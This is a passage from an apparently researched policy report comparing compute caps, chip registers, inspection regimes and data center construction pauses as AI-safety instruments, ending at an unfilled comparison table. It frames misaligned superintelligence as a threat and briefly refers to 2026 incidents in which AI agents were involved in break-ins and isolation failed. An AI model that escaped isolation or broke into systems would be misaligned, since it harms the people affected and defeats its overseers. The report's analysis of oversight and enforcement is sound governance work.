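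To hold capability steady, the cap has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. A legislature is unlikely to pass a new law every year, so it would have to either write a schedule into the statute or let a regulator adjust the cap. If a schedule cut the cap threefold each year but algorithms improved only twofold, the cap would be more than seven times too strict after five years. Under the draft treaty, the head of a technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the member governments on its council approved it. A legislature could give a national regulator a similar power.

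Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. A cap on effective compute could in principle stay the same while the adjustment changed, but the regulator would have to measure how good each developer's algorithms were, and those are among developers' most closely guarded secrets.

### What a limit on training misses

A cap that covers only the initial training run would miss later training, such as reinforcement learning, which can substantially improve a model. California's threshold counts this later training, and a cap should too.

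A developer could also divide one long run into several short ones, each below the cap. The simplest remedy is to apply the cap to all the compute used to train a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it was built from. The rule should also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, because the small model may learn to do much of what the large one can with little training compute of its own.

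A cap is harder to apply to models that already exist. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Since a cap cannot recall those weights, the draft treaty instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. This would prevent large changes to the models but would not stop people from using them.

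Running a model takes little compute compared with training it. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Running 1,200 copies, about the number of agents on the message board in the Hugging Face case, at 50 tokens per second each would take 1.2 × 10^16 operations per second, which 120 chips could supply at 10% utilisation. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model involved, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a cap on training compute would hardly limit how many agents a developer could run at once.

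Extra compute at inference can also partly replace training compute. A model that makes a hundred attempts at a problem, or reasons for longer before it answers, may match a larger model that tries once. A cap could in theory cover both kinds of compute by converting one into the other, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the conversion rate could vary with the task.

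A cap on all the compute a developer holds or uses would close most of these gaps. A company with a million chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year at 40% utilisation, enough for more than 120 runs of 10^26. A limit on single runs would leave nearly all of that available for experiments and agents. But a limit on the total would also restrict the compute used to serve customers, so a developer might have to turn customers away to free compute for research. If the aim is to slow research, it would be better to cap the compute a company uses for research and internal agents, and audit how it divides the rest.

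### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a cap is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) applied principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to a global moratorium, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combined existing ideas for limiting large runs into a "Compute Pause Button". The MIRI draft goes further than either paper by supplying the articles, numbers and inspection rules.

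The proposed cap on compute is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Its proponents argue that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, so there might be no chance to correct a mistake. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that many experts put the risk at around that level. They conclude that governments should keep AI development well short of the danger, for decades if necessary.

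The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 free of oversight. Each run in between would need advance written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medicine.

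Under the draft, all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to declared sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. The limit is this low because it has to make illegal training impractically slow outside those sites. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models in only six months, so the draft protects that limit much less well.

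Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly because it was slightly below the compute used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. If algorithms have kept improving threefold a year, that margin has probably gone, because a run of 10^24 in December 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 4 × 10^24 did in August 2025. They believed their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that delay could weaken it. Anyone adopting the draft now should recalculate its numbers.

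Two past treaties offer some support for a numerical limit, since they show that rival states can agree to one. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. But the naval treaty is little guide to how long a compute limit would last, because what developers can do with a given amount of compute triples each year, and the power of a battleship per ton did not grow that fast.

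### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

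Sanders argues that voluntary restraint is too weak for a danger on this scale, and that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" shouldn't write their own rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a researcher in OpenAI's safety division endorsed his bill, as did a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

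The pause is much easier to enforce than the ban. The bill defines superintelligence either as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or as one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Lawyers could argue over what counts as "most" in the first definition, and nobody can safely test whether a system meets the second. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities became unacceptable. The 10^25 line avoids this problem because a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it.

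The bill's weakest part is how the pause ends. A president who opposed AI could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts in the department vacant, and one who favoured the industry could fill them quickly and issue lax rules. The bill should instead list what the rules must contain and set a date by which Congress has to vote on extending the pause.

The penalties are far heavier than those in state law. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the prison terms would apply to certain decision-makers and outsiders who violated the law recklessly, and that companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit related assets. Such penalties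 would probably deter a large American company from an openly illegal run, but they would do less to prevent a run whose legal status was unclear or one in another country.

The bill remained in committee. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, but it has little chance of surviving a veto.

### Proposals to pace development

The developers' own proposals are milder. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations. The argument for pacing is that safety work needs time with each generation of models, and that a short delay gives up less of the technology's benefits than a long ban. A short delay also gives a cautious developer less reason to fear that a rival will overtake it.

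A regulator could pace development with a compute cap instead of a wait, setting an initial ceiling and raising it after developers had shown that their safeguards worked at the current level. The clause on "inputs" in the draft SAFE AI Act might allow this. The regulator would also need to account for better algorithms. If it raised the ceiling threefold in a year when algorithms also improved threefold, developers would get the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute.

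| Proposal | Limit | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | No training above 10^24 operations; approval needed above 10^22 | Strong evidence that alignment works, and agreement among the leading governments |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more; permanent ban on superintelligence | A staffed federal department and clear rules, for the pause only |
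| Pacing through compute | A ceiling that rises in steps | Safeguards that pass at the current step |

Pacing is the most flexible of these proposals and also the easiest to weaken, because developers would press for every increase and the regulator would depend on them for much of its evidence. The MIRI draft avoids that pressure by setting the limit very low and making it hard to change. But this limit would also forbid models that may well be harmless, including new ones no more capable than those already in use.

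### Finding the chips

Almost every enforcement plan relies on a register of AI chips. A register is feasible because the chips are expensive and specialised, and few companies can make them. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to list its clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until someone certified their destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrap and keep using it.

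Old chips are worth registering even though new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. As Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. If the world had ten million chips and a register covered 99% of them, the other 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

Cloud providers can help enforce a cap because they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They can multiply those numbers by the chip's peak speed to find the most compute the customer could have used, without looking at the customer's data. A developer could evade this check by renting from several providers under different names, so providers would have to verify who controls each large account and report its usage to one office that could add up the totals. The 2025 Senate bill calls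 for a plan that would include continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs, but leaves the details for later.

Electricity use reveals large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with servers and cooling included. The table uses the doubled figure and 40% utilisation. Its last column divides the run among unregistered clusters of 16 chips and assumes that they work together with no loss of speed.

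| Cap | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days | Power | 16-chip clusters needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | About 1,800 |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | About 180 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | About 18 |

A site that uses 140 megawatts needs a major grid connection, so the local utility will know about it. One that uses 1.4 megawatts could pass for an ordinary factory. A cluster of 16 chips needs about 22 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. Power records are therefore good evidence for enforcing a cap of 10^26 but nearly useless for detecting a small violation of a cap of 10^24. To detect one, inspectors would need tips from staff, sales records and a right to enter buildings at short notice.

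### Seeing what the chips are doing

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a new model or answering questions with an existing one. The MIRI draft would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to declared sites. Inspectors could examine the code, check which techniques the developer used and ask for copies of the model saved during training.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from ordinary use. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, which looks the same as ordinary use, but the developer later uses the results to change the weights. An inspector who measured only the chips' activity could mistake a large training run for heavy customer use. Checking whether the weights have changed would be more reliable, provided the developer couldn't show the inspector one model while training another.

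Mechanisms built into chips could eventually replace some inspectors. A chip might transmit its location, record what kind of work it had done, or be unable to run in a large group without a licence. Scher and colleagues support developing tamper-resistant versions, since finer control would allow more uses with fewer inspections. But they consider remote checks immature and think owners could circumvent them, for example by not installing the new firmware (the software built into the chip). Today's chips also lack strong protection against an owner who can take them apart.

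A law passed now should therefore rely on records and inspections. It could require verification features in new chips once independent engineers have tried to defeat those features. If they were added too early, a flaw in a mechanism that can shut down chips might let an attacker shut down a large part of the industry.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer that can't assemble a large cluster in one place might train a model across many small ones, but communication between them is an obstacle. A full copy of a model with 50 billion parameters, or weights, is 100 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it takes 32 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits per second and more than 13 minutes over one of 1 gigabit per second. In conventional training, chips exchange updates at every step, and a step lasts seconds, so slow connections would leave the chips idle most of the time.

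Researchers have reduced this obstacle with methods that let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges updates. If a site needs to communicate only once an hour, 13 minutes is tolerable. The MIRI draft tries to limit such schemes by counting machines as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task, and by capping the memory of an unregistered cluster at 1,280 gigabytes. Training often needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a cluster of that size could train a model of at most 80 billion parameters unless the developer used slower, more elaborate methods.

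A low cap would still be vulnerable to training spread across unregistered clusters. About 18 such clusters could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and their chips would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. If the distance between clusters halved their efficiency, a developer would need 36, which a small company could still easily afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 1,800 clusters costing about $900 million, and buying that many chips unnoticed would be much harder.

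Supporters of a low cap can best reply that secrecy is difficult even if the technology works. The organiser would have to buy hundreds of chips, recruit skilled engineers and trust all of them to keep quiet. Sales records could reveal the purchases, and a reward might persuade an engineer to report the project. The risk of exposure would probably stop most companies, but the argument is much less convincing if a government runs the project itself.

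Better algorithms would also force regulators to monitor smaller clusters. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after the first year and two after the second. After three years, a single H100 would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and they regard monitoring people's own machines as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

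### Smuggling and foreign developers

A national cap applies only where the government can enforce it. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause without enforcement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they show why the MIRI team wants a global agreement and why opponents of the Sanders bill talk about competition with China.

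The bill would partly address this problem by committing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement. But the domestic pause would start immediately, while negotiations could take years. Drafters could make the strictest limits depend on similar limits in China, but each government might then wait for the other to move first.

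A high cap also makes export controls easier to maintain. The 1,000 chips that can reach 10^24 in 29 days fit in 125 servers, which a smuggler could move in a few trucks. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 12,500 servers and a building with enough electricity to run them. The MIRI draft proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards so that a missing shipment would be noticed quickly. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so the scheme needs its cooperation. The draft suggests modelling this on the arrangement by which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

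American companies might also move their training abroad, so the law should apply to any run they control, wherever the chips are. It could also bar foreign developers from selling a model in the United States if they trained it above the cap. That would give companies that want American customers a reason to comply, but it wouldn't affect a military project or a model whose weights were free to download.

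If a country refuses to join, the MIRI draft calls for governments to start with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows them to escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions to stop the spread of weapons. This part of the proposal is uncomfortable because a dispute over what was happening inside a data center could lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers. Supporters reply that an uncontrolled race towards superintelligence could also lead to war. That argument is more persuasive to people who think superintelligence is likely without an agreement.

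### Research bans, surveillance and the case for waiting

Limiting compute does not stop people from developing better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. They admit that this is "normally a bad idea" but think a compute limit would fail without it. They expect enforcement to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and governments could use interviews and whistleblowers to check on their work. Governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. But an idea for training a model more efficiently may fit on a few pages, and testing it doesn't require a material like uranium. In the United States, a ban on publishing such ideas would also invite a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds.

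Critics fear that this much monitoring could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument is weaker for people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, because they will see the monitoring as trading a definite loss of privacy for protection from an uncertain threat. Narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce that loss, and a cap of 10^26 would require far less surveillance.

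The cost to chip owners would depend on how a government consolidated the chips. The MIRI draft mentions eminent domain, a government's power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. At about $31,000 per chip, a million H100s would cost $31 billion. Inspecting chips in place would be much cheaper but would work only at sites large enough to justify a team of inspectors.

Some people would prefer to build better defences and impose a cap only if the danger becomes clearer. Better defences would help against hacking, and the 2026 incidents showed how many systems need them. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may get a new capability before defenders have fixed everything, and that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. They add that a cap becomes harder to introduce each year it is delayed, as chips spread and developers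 build more capable models. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive measures.

A legislature that is undecided about a cap could still set up a chip register and require cloud providers to report very large customers. Scher and colleagues similarly propose transparency measures first and restrictions later. The register would cost developers little and would give regulators reliable figures on who has how much compute. Because it would take time to build, a government that waited for an emergency before starting could pass a cap but would have no means of enforcing it.

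## Pausing data center construction

A government can enforce a construction pause without a register of chips, because large data centers are hard to hide. A 50-megawatt data center uses about as much power as 25,000 homes, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch of proposed data center guardrails*. Its builder needs land, permits and usually a grid connection, and a government can withhold any of these. But most of the pauses that American states adopted or proposed in 2026 are meant to keep electricity bills down and protect water and land. Any effect on AI is incidental and usually delayed by the time it takes to build a data center.

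### What the pauses forbid

Most pauses stop officials from issuing permits, so a project that already has its permits can go ahead. A halt on grid connections lets a developer build a data center but not connect it to the grid. The federal bill goes furthest and would stop construction itself, even on half-finished sites.

| Measure | What it stops | Length | Stated aim | Position in December 2026 |
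|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Until Congress passes further laws | AI safety, jobs, bills, environment | In committee at the last recorded action |
| New York, executive order | State environmental permits at 50 megawatts or more | About a year, with no fixed end | Bills, water, noise | In force since 14 July |
| New York, legislature's bill | State environmental permits at 20 megawatts or more | One year | Energy, water, pollution | Passed; governor must decide by the end of the year |
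| Texas, executive order | New grid connections | Until an audit is complete | Apparently the grid | Ordered on 3 August |
| Virginia SB 843 | State and local approvals | 1 July 2027 to 1 July 2030 | Bills, power lines, water, land | Filed for the 2027 session |
| New Mexico | New large-scale projects | Perhaps 18 months | Electricity costs, water | Bill in preparation; incoming governor promises an order |
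| New Hampshire | New data centers, at 20 megawatts or more in one draft | To the end of 2027 or of 2028 | Electricity costs, water, environment | Two early drafts |

Towns and counties have adopted many more pauses. At least 18 Colorado cities and towns have one, and a state legislator is drafting another for the largest sites, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). Denton, Texas, approved a pause of only 90 days.

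Some evidence supports the worry about bills. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study which found that data centers raised wholesale power prices, most on grids that were already strained. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. It is the only one of these measures with AI safety among its main aims. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office calls it a "reasonable pause" to ensure "the safety of humanity".

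The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling, both of which are typical of buildings designed for AI chips. Construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law, so a company with a half-built site would have to stop work.

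To lift the pause, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent job displacement;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs;
- affected communities can reject a data center.

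One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the pause. Legislation can't fully meet some of these conditions, since no law can ensure that AI displaces nobody. In practice, the explicit ending matters most, because Congress could enact one whenever it had the votes and the president's signature. The pause would continue for as long as Congress and the president disagreed, which gives its supporters a strong position but could also leave it in place long after anyone thought it useful.

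The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine for illegal construction, so the government would presumably have to ask a court to stop it. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs. The reports wouldn't have to include how many AI chips a site holds or what the chips are doing. Adding those two items would give the government much of the register it would need for a compute cap.

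The bill has little chance of passing for now. When it was introduced, the AP reported in a story carried by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. PolicySoup's *S. 4214 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it in committee in August. Progressive Secretary's campaign page, *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*, describes the House bill as identical. Both bills lapse in early January unless they pass first.

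### New York and Texas

New York became the first state with a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July. The state's environmental regulator stopped reviewing incomplete applications to build or expand data centers that could use at least 50 megawatts, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The pause lasts until another department finishes an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

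The rules that are supposed to follow are at an early stage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order No. 62* (2026) lists a technical conference on grid connections, due by 31 December, and a white paper, due by 12 February 2027.

The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* gives certain university facilities as examples. A frontier developer could try to qualify by describing a training cluster as research, so drafters of similar orders would do better to exempt named institutions or non-commercial work.

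The 50-megawatt threshold may suit the grid, but it does little to limit AI training. A 49-megawatt site could run 35,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. At 40% utilisation, those chips would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 83 days.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts but exempt projects that had begun construction. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* predicted in July that Hochul would probably veto it. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that the bill had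 not yet reached her on 2 December.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centers on 3 August. The halt lasts until the grid operator, ERCOT, and the Public Utility Commission complete an audit, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Developers need a connection late in construction, so such a halt could delay buildings that are nearly ready and affect AI sooner than New York's pause, at least where developers can't generate their own power.

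### Virginia, New Mexico and New Hampshire

Virginia's SB 843 would be the longest of the state pauses and perhaps the hardest to get around. Potomac Local reports that it would stop local governments from approving any data center that needs a rezoning, a special permit or a site plan. It would also stop state agencies from approving grid connections or on-site power generation. Its sponsor, Senator Russet Perry, represents Loudoun County, the center of the state's data center industry, and complains of rising bills and of power lines across homes and farms.

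The bill would not take effect until July 2027, which gives developers more than six months to get approvals first. Perry expects some of them to have vested rights, meaning they are far enough through the approval process to have a legal right to continue. She told WTVR that she doesn't think the state can lawfully stop those projects. Governor Abigail Spanberger has not accepted calls for a statewide pause and prefers her own executive order on data center standards.

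New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large-scale data center projects on her first day in office. Legislators are separately discussing a pause of about 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*. One person drafting the permanent rules thinks the work could take 18 to 24 months, so the pause might expire before the rules are ready. The dispute centers on Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. A pause limited to new projects might not apply to Jupiter, although some legislators want the later rules to cover existing sites.

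The New Mexico plan is partly modelled on an 18-month pause that Maine's legislature passed earlier in 2026. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one small town's project. A dispute over a single popular project can evidently block a statewide bill, which is a reason to settle exemptions early.

New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, said in September that she would use the state's next budget, due in summer 2027, to propose a pause of "years". Legislators have drafted shorter pauses. Senator Daniel Innis, a Republican, wants one of less than a year, lasting until the end of 2027. Representative Thomas Cormen, a Democrat and retired computer science professor, wants one that lasts until the end of 2028. Cormen says he is worried about AI "getting out of control", but the safeguards he proposes concern power costs and clean energy.

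### When AI developers would feel a pause

When a permit pause starts, existing data centers keep running and developers can train the same models as before. Projects that already have approval usually continue too. Turner Lee and West point out in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings Institution, July 2026) that pauses will not slow projects already underway. A pause therefore doesn't affect the supply of computing power until the first data centers it blocked would have opened.

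*Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that New York's order would probably affect a 500-megawatt project in Genesee County. If the project would otherwise have received its last permit in July 2026 and construction takes two years, a one-year pause would delay its opening from July 2028 to July 2029. AI developers would lose no compute until July 2028, then go without the equivalent of about 360,000 H100s for one year.

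The builder could lose less time than the pause lasts, because New York's order doesn't cover local permits and the builder can pursue those in the meantime. If those permits would have taken eight months anyway, a one-year pause adds only four months.

The project is also a small part of the national total. *States move to adopt data center rules* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie is tracking 134 gigawatts of proposed American data centers. This project would be about 0.4% of that. All the large projects with requests for a grid connection in New York total more than 12 gigawatts, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). That equals about 9% of the national figure, although some of these projects aren't data centers. Many proposals never get built, so the real share is uncertain.

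A national pause would matter much more. Suppose one stops all new approvals during 2027 and building again takes two years. Without the pause, the power available for AI would double each year and total computing performance would grow 2.5 times. Performance per unit of power would therefore grow 1.25 times a year (2.5 divided by 2.0), as newer chips do more with the same electricity. The table sets January 2027 values at 1.

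| January | Power, no pause | Power, with pause | Performance, no pause | Performance, with pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2029 | 4 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2030 | 8 | 4 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| 2031 | 16 | 8 | 39.1 | 19.5 |

The pause has no effect until 2029, more than a year after it ends. Power then stays flat for a year, but computing performance rises by 25% as owners install better chips in the same buildings. From 2030 the country has half the computing performance it would otherwise have had, which puts it about nine months behind.

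If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, the pause delays capabilities by only about four months. These growth rates are assumptions. Builders might also catch up after the pause by starting every waiting project at once, if they could find enough electricians and power transformers.

The federal bill would act much faster because it stops buildings that are about to open. It also bans upgrades. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but server racks count as part of a data center, so replacing old chips with better ones probably qualifies. If so, total performance would stay at its starting level during the pause, instead of growing to 2.5 times that level after one year and 6.3 times after two. A drafter who wants this effect should mention chips explicitly and say whether an owner may replace a broken chip with a newer model.

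Even if a pause in data center construction made chips scarce, developers would decide which activities to cut back. A developer that uses 40% of its chips for research and the rest for customers, for example, could raise the research share to 60% by charging more or limiting free use. It would then have 50% more computing power for research without any new data centers. A pause might therefore reduce the public's use of AI before it slowed the training of more capable models, which is roughly the opposite of what people worried about AI safety want.

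### Relocation and self-powered sites

A developer that can't build in one place may build in another. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers Until Public Protections Are in Place* gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute therefore argues that the federal government should impose a pause. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argued against a 12-month pause in New York on similar grounds, warning that it would push investment elsewhere.

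Whether a pause fails when data centers relocate depends on its aim. Glen Sturtevant, a Virginia state senator who wants an indefinite pause, told WTVR that "there are 49 other states where they can go". If the aim is to protect Virginia's farms and water, he is right not to worry about relocation. But a new site across the border can still raise electricity bills, because neighbouring states often share a grid. Relocation within the country does nothing for AI safety, since the same chips run the same models elsewhere.

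Moving construction abroad could make matters worse, because American inspectors could not inspect the site. The federal bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that guarantee everything the bill lists, so it would in effect ban nearly all exports of AI chips, even to allies. The ban would give other governments a reason to copy the American rules, but also to buy chips from other suppliers.

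Developers could avoid a halt on grid connections by generating their own power. New Hampshire already has a law that allows off-grid generation, and developers elsewhere are turning to diesel. A site with its own generators may spare its neighbours higher electricity bills while making their air worse, and it has the same effect on AI as a site on the grid. SB 843 would address this by also stopping the state from approving on-site generation.

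### Definitions and lawsuits

A threshold in megawatts is easy to measure, but it gives developers a reason to build just below it or divide a project. A 90-megawatt campus could become two 45-megawatt sites, each under New York's limit. The federal bill counts connected sites together if the same company or its affiliates own or operate them. It would not clearly cover two sites in different towns, or two neighbouring sites with unrelated owners that both rent to one AI developer. A rule for AI should also count together the sites that one AI developer uses.

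The alternative test, AI "at scale", is vague enough that a court could read it to cover a modest university cluster or to exclude a large one. Most of the state measures avoid this ambiguity by covering all large data centers. That is sensible for protecting the grid, but it means a pause also stops construction of data centers for banking, video and other ordinary computing.

Existing buildings need a rule too. Laurel Stavis, a New Hampshire legislator, proposes that converting a building into a data center of 50 megawatts should trigger a review by the local zoning board. Without such a rule, a developer could buy an old factory that already has a strong grid connection and avoid most of the process.

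Courts have decided few cases on these pauses. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says a permanent local ban would almost certainly fail because it would exclude a lawful use of land. Local governments have therefore turned to temporary pauses. Developers can argue that the local body had no power to impose a pause, that it broke the rules on notice or public meetings, or that state law overrides the pause. In many courts a resolution can't suspend an ordinance, so a council that uses one to impose a pause could lose on that ground alone. If a board rejects a particular project, a court may also require evidence in the record, and neighbours' unsupported complaints won't be enough.

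A drafter can reduce these risks by setting a fixed end date, requiring a study during the pause, and setting a clear cutoff date by which projects must have reached a certain stage to continue. New York's order has the study and the cutoff but no fixed end date, which could become a weakness if the study runs late.

### Bargaining power and the Brookings reply

Supporters can fairly say that a pause is simple. Inspectors, journalists and neighbours can all see whether construction has stopped without access to a developer's code or logs. A government could also impose a pause while it was still learning how to check a sandbox or write a standard for auditors. Sanders argues that Congress is "way behind" in understanding AI, and a pause would mainly give legislators time to catch up.

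The federal bill would also create bargaining power. A company that dislikes regulation now gains from delay, because it can keep building while Congress debates. Under the bill, delay would cost the company money, giving it a reason to help pass the laws that would end the pause. The pressure would be weaker on companies that already own large data centers, which could charge more for scarce computing power and might be content to wait, while a start-up that needed new capacity could fail.

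Turner Lee and West reply that a pause is no substitute for oversight, and that governments need to hold the companies accountable. Critics with very different politics at least partly agree. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking construction a tempting shortcut that leaves the harder work of democratic oversight undone. The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "misguided policy sledgehammer" that might not solve the underlying problems.

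The Brookings argument is convincing about the state pauses. New York can lift its pause after it finishes a study of water, power and air, without requiring any developer to change how it trains or tests a model. Even for electricity, a direct rule may work better than a pause. Pennsylvania's governor signed an order in August that requires data centers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to win local approval before they get state permits, as McGuireWoods explains. Builders can start as soon as they comply.

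The argument is weaker against the federal bill, which makes oversight a condition of lifting the pause. But the oversight it requires is a review of AI products before release, which would have missed the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. If the pause's bargaining power is meant to serve AI safety, the conditions for lifting it should include isolation during training and testing, and a duty to report when isolation fails.

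## Comparing how much harm each instrument would prevent

One way to compare the four instruments is to ask what each would have done about the incidents of 2026 if it had been in force since 1 January that year. The answer depends on how strict each rule is. The table assumes a broad reporting duty (covering near misses, with a 72-hour deadline and required notice to the victim), isolation rules with all seven duties, a cap of 10^26 operations on any training run, and a national pause on approving new data centers.

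### The 2026 cases with each rule in force

| Case | Incident reporting | Isolation rules | Compute cap | Construction pause |
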